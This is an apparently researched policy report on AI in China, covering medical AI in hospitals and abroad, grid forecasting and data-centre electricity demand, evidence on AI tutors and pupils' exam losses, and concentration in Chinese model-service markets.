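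This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the drug works. Each group had only about 18 people, so a few who happened to do well could have raised the average. Breathing tests also depend on how hard the patient blows. The trial tested three doses, which gave three chances for one to look good by luck. Twelve weeks is too short to learn whether the drug extends the lives of people with a disease that lasts for years. The developers note that earlier drug targets for this disease have not led to effective treatments.

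Side effects were rare but included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium. The liver damage could matter more if patients took the drug for years. Insilico's planned American trial would enrol 60 people for up to 12 weeks, again mainly to study safety. Showing that rentosertib works would take a much larger and longer trial.

### Language models in hospitals

A language model can reach patients much faster than a new drug because hospitals can download the model. Few hospitals anywhere used language models in everyday care before 2025, according to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a review from December 2025. DeepSeek's open-weight models then spread quickly through Chinese hospitals. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, from June 2026, compares how 20 of the country's highest-rated hospitals set them up. The Chinese military's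 main hospital runs a DeepSeek model on Huawei's Ascend chips and requires all data to stay inside the building. Peking Union Medical College Hospital combines DeepSeek with other open models for patient care and management.

Some of these uses have little to do with treating patients. Peking University First Hospital uses DeepSeek and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer research questions, read the literature and edit papers. All of this could count as adoption under AI Plus. The survey also warns that what works for large hospitals may not suit most others.

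*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal study from November 2025, describes hospitals using DeepSeek to direct patients to the right department, help doctors make decisions and manage patients' health afterwards. A wrong treatment can be much worse for the patient than a visit to the wrong department, which wastes a few hours.

Doctors have raised concerns about privacy and errors. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), three neurosurgeons at Peking Union, list privacy, cost and the difficulty of understanding a model's answers as the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals. They think DeepSeek helps with all three. A hospital can run it on its own computers, so patient records don't have to go to an outside company. It is also cheap, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers, although a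 model can write convincing reasoning for a wrong answer.

Language models sometimes invent plausible-sounding facts, even when they run inside a hospital, and *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment* says studies have often overlooked the danger to patients. It cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, only 5 per cent of which used data from real patients. In one well-known test of 159 cases, a Google system made more accurate diagnoses than family doctors, but the patients were actors with prepared stories. Real patients forget symptoms, have several illnesses at once and bring incomplete records. A doctor may catch a model's mistake in a hospital, but someone who asks a health app at home may have nobody to check the answer.

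### What reaches patients abroad

Open-weight models are the easiest for other countries to adopt. In September 2026 DAMO and several hospitals released RADAR, which checks scans of 18 abdominal organs for 146 conditions, including cancers. Anadolu Agency reported the release abroad in *Alibaba open-sources AI model detecting cancer, 150 medical conditions* (2026). Hospitals in other countries can run RADAR on their own machines instead of sending patients' scans to China, which privacy law might forbid. However, RADAR needs scans taken with contrast dye, so it can help doctors examine people who are already ill but is not suited to screening healthy people.

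Companies can also sell finished systems. iFeng's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到“看脸”了* ("AI against cancer has fast-forwarded to 'reading faces'", 2026) says that DAMO's cancer screening has reached nine countries and regions and served people more than 20 million times. It gives no source and does not say how much of the screening took place outside China. Drugs reach other countries more slowly, because each country's regulator wants its own evidence before approving them.

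A model that works in one place may do worse in another. *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies* describes GRAPE, a Chinese model that looks for stomach cancer in scans taken without dye. In one study, it wrongly flagged about 5 in 100 people without the disease at one regional hospital and about 14 in 100 at another. Hospitals in another country could differ even more. Cao and colleagues tested PANDA in the Czech Republic as well as in China and Taiwan, but say it needs more testing outside East Asia. DAMO has tried its newer model for oesophageal cancer on more than 80,000 cases in three countries, according to the Guangzhou newspaper New Express.

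These models are especially useful in China because it has about half of the world's cancers of the digestive tract. In a country where a cancer is half as common, the share of alarms that are correct would fall by nearly half, even if the software worked just as well. PANDA is also cheap to use in China because many people there already have a CT scan at their annual check-up. Wang gives the price in Ningbo as about $25 before insurance. Where scanners are scarce or few healthy people have scans, a health service would have to pay for the scan as well as the software.

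Finally, patients have to trust the result enough to come back for follow-up tests. Even in Ningbo, some may refuse because they suspect the hospital only wants their money. Patients abroad may have similar doubts about their own hospitals, and some will also be wary of Chinese software. FDA approval could reassure them, because they would no longer have to rely on Alibaba's own claims.

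## How AI could change energy supply and demand

AI can help power companies waste less electricity and factories use less of it, but the data centres that train and run AI models need more and more electricity. The balance between these effects matters a lot in China, which still burns a great deal of coal while it builds wind and solar power very quickly.

### How forecasting saves wind and solar power

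The power stations on a grid must always produce almost exactly as much electricity as people are using. This is fairly easy with coal plants, because operators can turn them up or down, but wind and solar output changes with the weather. *Deep dive*, an analysis of Chinese energy policy by the consultancy Trivium China, explains that a relatively small number of large, steady coal and hydroelectric plants once dominated the country's grid. Now the grid also has to absorb power from vast numbers of scattered wind and solar farms.

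A coal plant can take hours to start, so grid operators plan a day ahead. Forecasting models use weather data and each wind or solar farm's past output to estimate how much it will produce. Other models estimate demand, which rises on hot afternoons when people turn on their air conditioners. Operators then schedule enough coal plants to cover the difference, with some to spare in case the forecast is wrong.

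An example with invented numbers shows how a bad forecast wastes clean power. Suppose a region will need 100 gigawatts (GW) at noon tomorrow, and the forecast for wind and solar is 60 GW, give or take 20. They might produce only 40 GW, so the operator starts 60 GW of coal plants. If those plants can't run below half power, they will produce at least 30 GW, which leaves room for 70 GW of wind and solar. If 80 GW of wind and solar turns out to be available, 10 GW is wasted, which engineers call curtailment. Suppose instead that a better model had forecast 75 GW, give or take 5. The operator would have started only 30 GW of coal plants, which could run at as little as 15 GW, and the grid could have used all 80 GW of wind and solar.

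Batteries can store some of the surplus for the evening, but their operators also need good forecasts, because a battery that is full by 11 a.m. can't store the surplus at noon. Software can coordinate thousands of small batteries, electric cars and air conditioners so that they act like one large power station, an arrangement engineers call a virtual power plant.

None of these uses requires a frontier model. A model that forecasts wind can be far smaller than a chatbot, so the AI systems that save electricity on the grid are mostly separate from those that use so much of it.

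### China's plan and its progress

In September 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued a plan for AI in energy as part of AI Plus. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the plan into English as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). By 2027, the two agencies want at least five specialised large models in use across the power grid, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, and at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy. By 2030, they want China's AI for energy to be among the best in the world.

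The plan covers fossil fuels as well as forecasting and virtual power plants. CSET mentions using AI to replace workers in dangerous coal mining and offshore drilling jobs. That would be good for the workers, but it could raise emissions if it also made coal and oil cheaper to produce.

The energy industry easily met the target of five models. In June 2026, China Daily's *AI integration plan for China energy sector* (2026) reported that the industry had already introduced dozens. The National Energy Administration had published its first annual report on AI and energy a few days earlier. Seetao's *China's first annual report on AI integration in the energy sector* (2026) summarises that report and similarly describes large models in use across the industry's branches.

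The number of models does not show how much electricity or coal they have saved. To find out, a grid operator could run its old and new forecasts side by side for a year, compare the errors, and work out how many coal plants it could have left off. Comparing curtailment before and after the new model arrived would not be enough, because a new power line or a less windy year would also change curtailment. Without a side-by-side comparison, claims that AI has cut waste are hard to judge.

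CSET points out that the 2025 plan does not explain how China will supply enough electricity for AI itself. Four government bodies issued a further plan to address this in May 2026. Wang's *四部门发文促进人工智能与能源双向赋能* (2026) ("Four departments issue a document to promote the mutual empowerment of AI and energy"), a Xinhua report, says the plan contains 29 tasks. Another Xinhua report, *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026), gives the plan's main aims for 2030 as a significant increase in the clean energy available to AI data centres and much wider use of AI in the energy industry. Neither aim comes with a figure, so it will be hard to tell whether China has achieved them.

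### How much electricity data centres use

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. Their consumption grew by 17 per cent that year, and by 50 per cent in data centres that focus on AI. The IEA expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

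Later in 2026 the agency's World Energy Outlook raised the 2030 projection slightly, to 1,000 TWh. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The projection would be higher without shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections.

China's computing centres used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to a National Energy Administration figure reported by Seetao. This would be about 35 per cent of the IEA's world total, but the two agencies may not count the same buildings.

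Much of this electricity comes from coal. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects coal to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, with most of the rest from renewables and a little from nuclear power and gas. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* gives the same coal share for all Chinese data centres, not just those for AI. Data centres would then have roughly the same mix as the rest of the country. China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), aims for half of all electricity to come from non-fossil sources by 2030.

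### Could a better grid make up for the data centres?

A rough calculation for China in 2030 requires the country's total electricity use, which we can estimate from international forecasts. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* cites an IEA forecast that world consumption will grow by 5,400 TWh, from 28,200 to 33,600. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* expects nearly half of that increase, or about 2,700 TWh, to come from China. Crellin (2026), in *Global electricity demand surge forecast by IEA*, gives China's growth rate as 4.9 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over five years. If 2,700 TWh is 27 per cent of what China used in 2025, it used about 10,000 TWh that year.

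The remaining assumptions are guesses. Suppose that wind and solar could supply a third of China's electricity in 2030, that the grid would waste 6 per cent of this without better software, and that AI cuts the waste to 4 per cent. Suppose also that the electricity use of Chinese data centres doubles, as the IEA expects for the world.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China's electricity use in 2030 | 10,000 TWh, plus 27% | 12,700 TWh |
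| Possible wind and solar output | One third of the total | About 4,200 TWh |
| Saving from better grid operation | Waste falls from 6% to 4% | About 84 TWh |
| Added demand from data centres | 170 TWh doubles to 340 | 170 TWh |
| Added demand minus saving | | About 86 TWh |

In this example, the saving covers about half of the added demand. To cover all of it, AI would have to cut the waste from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. If data centres tripled their consumption instead, they would add 340 TWh, and eliminating all of the roughly 250 TWh now wasted would not cover the increase.

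Together, the better grid and the new data centres would increase coal power by 86 TWh, assuming coal plants run less when other supply rises and more when demand rises. The grid would save 84 TWh of coal power, and the data centres would add 170 TWh. If we instead count only the half of the data centres' electricity that comes from coal, they add 85 TWh and the net effect is close to zero. But this leaves out the wind and solar power they use, which could have replaced coal elsewhere. The first comparison is fairer unless companies build new wind and solar farms for the data centres that they would not have built otherwise.

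AI can also save energy outside the power grid, where the potential is much larger. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use. That equals about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. In energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement, better-run production could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. China has a great deal of heavy industry and, as the IEA notes, is particularly focused on applying AI across its economy. But the IEA's estimate of savings assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to using AI, and many may not.

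### When savings lead to more use

People often respond to an energy saving by using more energy, which economists call the rebound effect. If a factory cuts its electricity use by 10 per cent, its products become cheaper to make, so it may sell more of them. If making the extra products takes 4 per cent of the electricity the factory originally used, it loses four tenths of the saving, a rebound of 40 per cent. In the grid example, a rebound of 30 per cent would reduce the saving from 84 TWh to 59 TWh.

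A rebound above 100 per cent means total consumption rises, and AI itself may be an example. The IEA says the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If each task needed a tenth of the energy, people would have to run 15 times as many for the total to rise by half. But many tasks also became more demanding, since generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Not all of this growth is rebound, because some people would have started using AI even if it had not become more efficient.

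AI could also raise energy use by making the economy grow faster. The IEA thinks this growth could add 1 to 4 per cent to the world's energy demand in 2035, mostly in rich countries and especially the United States. At the upper end, this increase would exceed the 3 per cent that AI might save.

### What better models cannot fix

More accurate forecasts and earlier warnings of equipment failure depend largely on better models. Many of the other savings depend on power lines and on the rules for buying and selling electricity. If the line out of a windy region is full, any extra power is wasted, even with a perfect forecast. Software can help a little by showing how much more an existing line can safely carry, but carrying more than that requires another line.

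Prices matter as well. If a province has already promised to buy a fixed amount of coal power, it has no reason to buy cheap wind power from its neighbour. The owner of an electric car won't bother charging it at noon, when there is plenty of solar power, if electricity costs the same all day. China's *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* aims to have a unified national electricity market basically in place by 2030. If the market is delayed, China could have excellent forecasting models and still waste a lot of wind and solar power.

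Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to using AI was a lack of digital skills. Scattered data and worries about privacy and cyberattacks also held them back. The IEA finds that energy policies and technologies affect future energy demand much more than any economic growth that AI might cause.

### Is electricity an advantage for China?

Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, told China Daily that China's strong grid and fast-growing renewables could give it an advantage in the AI race. Demand figures support his view. With growth of 4.9 per cent, China adds nearly 500 TWh of demand a year, almost three times what all its computing centres used in 2025. In the calculation above, data centres account for only about 6 per cent of the growth in Chinese demand to 2030. In the United States they account for about half of the growth expected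 this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

American developers often have to wait for a grid connection, and some are building their own gas-fired power plants instead. The IEA calculates that developers who do this need to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses for a reliable supply. China plans to increase its generating capacity from 3,890 to 5,400 GW by 2030. This increase is more than 12 times the 120 GW of data-centre capacity that, according to Mint, the world will add in that time. But much of the increase will be solar panels, which produce nothing at night.

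For data centres, cheap electricity probably matters less than a quick grid connection. If electricity had been one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper in 2025, the world's data centres would have saved less than $5 billion. Companies invested $565 billion in data centres that year, so a delay that leaves expensive chips idle can easily cost more than a high electricity bill. China's energy advantage also depends on having enough chips to use the power, and export controls limit its chip supply.

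China can also profit from data centres in other countries, because they need transformers, batteries and electronics for handling large currents. The IEA warns that a few producers, notably in China, supply some of the critical inputs. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that trade in solar panels and batteries also grew after the 2026 disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz cut oil supplies. Crellin says emerging and developing economies will account for 80 per cent of the growth in electricity demand. China makes up nearly half of the growth, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for the others. These other countries could use Chinese equipment and forecasting software to build cleaner grids at lower cost.

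Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, told governments that they "must take care not to replace one dependency with another". The risk depends on the product. Solar panels keep working for decades even if China stops exporting them, but grid software needs regular updates, and whoever supplies the updates may be able to interfere with the power supply. A government might therefore reasonably buy panels from China and still want to control its grid software.

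## How AI could improve or harm schooling

Good teachers are scarce in rural China. AI could give pupils there some of the individual help that their teachers have no time for. But a model that can explain a maths problem can also solve it, and a pupil who hands in the model's answer may learn nothing.

### How a tutoring program works

Secondary-school classes in one central Chinese county have 50 to 60 pupils, so a teacher usually has to give everyone the same exercise. A tutoring program can give each pupil a different one. It uses the pupil's past answers to estimate what they know, often with a method like the one CAISI used to compare AI models, and picks an exercise they will probably manage, but not easily. If the pupil gets it wrong, the program offers a hint, lowers its estimate and gives an easier exercise.

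Exercises matched to a pupil's level can work better than ordinary practice. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang et al., 2025) cites a study in which junior middle school pupils learned more from exercises slightly above their level than from exercises chosen at random. Older teaching programs relied on questions and hints that people wrote in advance. A language model can write new ones and respond to a pupil's own explanation.

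All of this depends on pupils doing the work themselves. Pupils who copy from a chatbot skip the effort of recalling the method and finding their own mistakes, which is much of the point of practice. Copied answers also cause the tutoring program to rate the pupil too highly and assign exercises that are too hard.

### What the Education Ministry allows

In May 2025 China's Education Ministry issued two guides, one on teaching pupils about AI and one on using generative AI in schools. People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) describes a tiered programme in which pupils return to the subject at a higher level as they get older. For 2025 to 2027, Guangzhou's education bureau requires schools to teach at least three AI lessons a term in grades 1 and 2, and at least one every two weeks in grades 3 to 8. The ministry also wants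 schools to count AI literacy in their overall evaluations of pupils, according to *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, a summary by the consultancy China Policy.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) sets the strictest limits for the youngest pupils. It tells primary schools to stop pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it in class. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may analyse the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent", and older pupils may explore how the technology works. No pupil should simply copy AI output into homework. Teachers may not use AI as a substitute for teaching or have it answer pupils' questions directly. Local education departments are to keep a list of the tools schools can use.

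However, the ministry recommends AI "digital teachers" for regions short of staff. These would answer pupils' questions and pass difficult cases on to people, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on having AI answer questions directly. A list of approved tools for schools also does little to limit pupils' use of chatbots on their phones at home.

### Computer exercises and recorded lessons

*Persistence of learning gains from computer assisted learning* describes a randomised experiment with 2,741 boarding pupils in 72 rural Chinese schools, carried out long before language models arrived. A year and a half of computer-assisted lessons raised maths scores by 0.25 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 40th.

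A much larger programme used technology to give rural pupils access to good teaching. In 2000 only 14 per cent of teachers in rural secondary schools had a bachelor's degree, compared with 32 per cent in cities, and subsidies had persuaded few good teachers to move to rural areas. From 2004 the government asked some of the country's best teachers to record lectures and sent these to rural schools by satellite and on discs. The programme reached more than 100 million pupils and cost 11.1 billion yuan, or about 110 yuan per pupil.

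*The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* (Bianchi, Lu and Song, 2020) measured the programme's effects seven to ten years later. The equipment arrived in different counties in different years, so the researchers could compare people young enough to be in middle school when it came with people just too old, and check whether the timing of the difference in each county matched the equipment's arrival. People who had the lectures in middle school completed 0.85 more years of education, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Chinese, and earned 59 per cent more. The researchers calculate that the programme closed about a fifth of the urban-rural gap in education.

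These figures come from a draft, but Bianchi and colleagues published the final version in 2022. The rise in earnings is surprisingly large for less than one extra year of education. The researchers allowed for each county's existing trend, but other changes in the same counties at the same time could explain part of the rise. The gains in test scores are easier to believe because they are close to those in the boarding-school experiment.

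Bianchi and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to the lectures rather than the computers. A local teacher stayed in the room to fix technical problems and keep pupils working. The programme is therefore good evidence that technology can bring scarce teaching skill to rural schools, but it provides little evidence about what happens when pupils are alone with a chatbot.

### Trials of AI tutors

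Dai and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran two five-week randomised trials in high-school physics. In one, 121 pupils had to use a system that recommended material. Weak pupils who received AI-written hints gained 0.67 standard deviations. Average pupils who received the workbook's ordinary answers did worse by 0.54. Strong pupils gained nothing and became worse at managing their own study. In the other, 266 pupils could ask the AI for help when they wanted it. Strong pupils gained 0.38 standard deviations, while weaker pupils became less independent in their learning.

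The study provides only limited evidence that weak pupils need a structured system and strong ones should decide for themselves. The 121 pupils were spread across three levels of ability, with about 40 in each, and the researchers divided each group again between AI and workbook. They also tested many combinations of pupils and outcomes, so a few of the results could be due to chance.

Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils. Those who could get direct answers from GPT-4 did better on practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower in an unaided, closed-book maths exam, as Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. A version that gave other pupils teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely prevented this harm.

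University students have done better with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. Most users asked the model to explain things. The few who had it write for them, probably fewer than ten, handed in much better essays than the control group but wrote no better on their own a week later.

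Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, for example by making it withhold answers. In four of them, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners who used the same tool without the steering. The other two showed no difference.

An AI tutor may match a human one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested Google's teaching model on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils solved new problems on the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time after help from the model, and 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. However, the companies were testing their own product, and the trial was small enough that the difference may be due to chance.

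The research is still weak. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on whether people remember what AI tutors teach them or can apply it to new problems. A widely read review by two researchers at Hangzhou Normal University claimed large benefits, but its journal has retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

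### What pupils do when nobody is watching

The largest study of Chinese pupils who chose their own AI tools is observational rather than randomised. Strömberg and colleagues used exam and homework records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. Almost none of these pupils used generative AI in 2022, but about 80 per cent did by June 2025. The researchers compared each new user's change in scores with the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. The two groups had nearly identical scores before the first group started using it.

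About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and their time on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. In maths, exam scores fell by 22 per cent, or 0.84 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 20th percentile.

Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users. Strömberg and colleagues think most of these pupils were handing in the model's answers. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Pupils who used AI for an hour a week or less lost 5 per cent, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent.

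This helps explain why the American undergraduates learned more with AI and the Chinese pupils learned less. The undergraduates worked under supervision, and on average those with AI studied for about as long as those without it. The Chinese pupils spent much less time on their homework once they used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in maths. After ChatGPT's release, high-school pupils spent 31 per cent less time on problems that AI can easily solve. Among college students, the decline disappeared when they were supervised.

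The Chinese results may still exaggerate the harm. The main objection in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank article about the study, is that some pupils' parents have left home to work elsewhere. These children often do worse at school, and might also turn to AI because nobody is there to help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who did not use AI saw their average scores fall by more than 20 per cent in six months. So family problems could explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

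The size of the effect is also puzzling, since the lost homework time was only 5 to 6 per cent of pupils' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice and that pupils who copied it probably copied other schoolwork too. Alternatively, some pupils may have lost interest in school first, and then both used AI and stopped listening in class.

The harm might shrink with experience. Among pupils who had used AI for five months, the loss fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025, perhaps because pupils and teachers adapted. But university and high-school entrance exams cover several years of material, so losses in those exams build up slowly. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 18 per cent lower in the university exam and 24 per cent lower in the high-school one. Those estimates are less certain because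 few pupils had started using AI that early.

*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay opposed to AI in schools, stresses that using AI did not improve exam results even for pupils who spent as much time on homework as before. This is a fair objection to the claim that pupils only need to learn to use AI well. But these pupils' results did not fall much either, which suggests that schools should worry most about work that pupils no longer do themselves.

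China's strictest limits on pupils' AI use may protect the wrong age group. Rismanchian and colleagues found no detectable change in study time in grade 5. In the Chinese county, exam scores fell by 24 per cent in grades 7 to 9 and by 17 per cent in grades 10 to 12. Primary pupils may have been safer partly because they used AI less, so these findings don't justify lifting the limits on them. But they do suggest that pupils in grades 7 to 9 need more than a warning not to copy.

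### Cities and poor counties

Pupils no longer have to live in a rich city to use AI. In the county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, output per person is below $6,000 a year, yet most pupils use free or cheap Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Children from the poorest families were less likely to use AI, but those from the richest families were not the most likely to use it. The survey missed about a tenth of pupils, mainly in remote villages, where access may be worse.

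Supervision is harder to provide than software. Teachers in the county said high-school pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which may be why their losses were smaller. A city school with more staff can watch how pupils use AI, and educated parents can check homework. A village child whose parents work in a distant city may have no one to do either. The gap between city and rural pupils could therefore widen even if they all had the same app.

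Within the county, AI seems to have narrowed the gap between pupils by harming stronger pupils more. The strongest third lost 24 per cent in exams and the weakest third lost 16 per cent.

Strömberg and colleagues note that earlier computer-assisted learning programmes in rural China worked well only when organisers followed the plan and monitored pupils closely. This suggests that a poor county could do better by using AI in the classroom with a teacher present, and by setting homework that pupils later have to explain or repeat without help. Homework marks alone are a poor guide to how much pupils have learned. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worst in exams. Individual teachers may also miss the problem because they usually see results in only one subject.

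### Records and filtered answers

A tutoring program has to store a pupil's mistakes to choose the next exercise. The ministry's guide goes much further, recommending software that assesses how pupils think, tracks what they read and uses data on their behaviour to warn of psychological crises. It also suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under the guidance of teachers and parents.

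Such a warning could help a child in serious trouble. But the guide also tells pupils not to enter personal information into AI tools, and they can hardly confide in an assistant without doing so. The guide leaves data-protection rules to local education departments, so a pupil's privacy may depend on where they live. Pupils who think the school will see everything they type may avoid asking the basic questions that a patient tutor is most useful for.

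The ministry wants AI content in schools to be "correct in direction". Political filtering matters little in a lesson on fractions, but a pupil who asks about a sensitive historical event may get no answer or only the official one, and may not know that anything is missing. Exams would not reveal the gap if they also required the official account.

### What other countries could learn

The harm would probably carry over to other countries more easily than the benefits. Pupils can copy answers from a Chinese model as easily as from an American one, and the fall in exam scores was similar in Turkey and China. The benefits depend more on local conditions. China's recorded lectures followed the national curriculum and reached schools with a teacher in every room. A school abroad might have neither suitable lessons nor enough teachers to supervise them. Still, the benefits of educational software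 are not unique to China, as Strömberg and colleagues cite Indian studies in which well-designed adaptive software improved results in maths and Hindi.

Open-weight models are easier to adapt. An education ministry abroad could take a Chinese model, add its own textbooks and set it to give hints instead of answers, though it would have to check what the model tells pupils about history and politics. A good result for one tutor may not apply to another built on the same model, because the Turkish trial got very different results from two tutors that both used GPT-4.

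China's frequent closed-book exams also revealed the losses within months. In a country that relies more on coursework, AI could raise marks for years while pupils learned less. A ministry could guard against this by first introducing an AI tutor in randomly chosen schools, then comparing their pupils' results on a year-end closed-book test with those of pupils in other schools.

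## How AI markets could end up in few hands

Hospitals, grid operators and schools will get more out of AI if they can buy it cheaply and switch suppliers. Both become harder if only a few companies can afford to build and run the best models.

### Why size helps

Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) calls this a classic case of economies of scale. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on training and $10 on serving each customer. With 100 million customers, it breaks even by charging each one $20. A rival with the same expenses but only 10 million customers has to charge $110. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a company that has paid for the training can enter many markets at once.

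Training has also become more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for the leading models roughly tripled each year for about 15 years. If the market for AI grows more slowly than that, it can support fewer and fewer developers. Newcomers also need chips, which are scarce. In early 2024, NVIDIA had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they prefer employers with plenty of chips.

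A developer with many users can learn from what they ask and where the model fails. This advantage is limited because each extra piece of data tends to improve the model less than the one before. Chatbots also lack the main attraction of a social network, which becomes more useful to people as their friends join. Korinek and Vipra worry more that the leader could pull further ahead by using AI to build better AI. Anthropic also expects that this could happen.

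Finally, some AI developers own cloud services or popular apps. A cloud owner can give its own models the best terms, and an app owner can make its own assistant the default. Customers may still gain, because a company that handles every stage adds one profit margin instead of several.

Predictions of concentration have been wrong before. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But fierce competition can lead to concentration. Companies with similar products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, which leaves no money for training. Weaker companies give up, and the survivors can then raise prices. Many markets for digital platforms went this way after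 the early 2000s.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses ten equal firms, which gives an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000.

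Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 per cent of the market accounts for more than half of the 3,000 points. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

### China's price war

Chinese businesses can pay to use a model on a cloud company's servers instead of running one themselves. In May 2024 ByteDance started a price war in this market. It cut the price of its flagship Doubao model by 99.3 per cent, to 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu quickly cut their prices too.

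Cheng, in *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*, puts ByteDance's share of tokens at 49.2 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 49.5 per cent for the whole year, so it kept its lead even though almost every Chinese cloud company had entered the market by then. Cheng attributes this to scale. For example, software that saves earlier calculations for reuse is expensive to maintain and worthwhile only with heavy use. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, says a one-point improvement in how fully servers are used is worth 100 times as much across a million servers as across 10,000. The article is favourable to ByteDance, but its market share figures come from the research firm IDC.

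The market is growing very fast but is still small. IDC reports that customers paid 3.07 billion yuan (about $430 million) for 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, or roughly 1.6 yuan per million. It forecasts that they will pay 18.6 billion yuan for 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, which implies that the average price will fall by about 70 per cent. Some of that fall could come from customers moving to cheaper uses. IDC expects providers to compete more on performance and software tools from now on, and KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* reports the same change of strategy at ByteDance.

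### Who leads in China

Which company leads depends on the market. The table combines IDC's figures for model services, as reported by Yicai Global (2025), with two sets of cloud figures from *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. A dash means the source gives no figure. We calculated the last row from the shares above it, and the companies left out are probably too small to change it much.

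| Company | Model services, by tokens, first half of 2025 | AI cloud, by revenue, first half of 2025 | All public cloud, by revenue, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 49% | 14.8% | – |
| Alibaba | 27% | 35.8% | 26.8% |
| Baidu | 17% | 6.1% | – |
| Huawei | – | 13.1% | 12.9% |
| Tencent | – | 7% | 7.9% |
| China Telecom | – | – | 12.3% |
| China Mobile | – | – | 9.4% |
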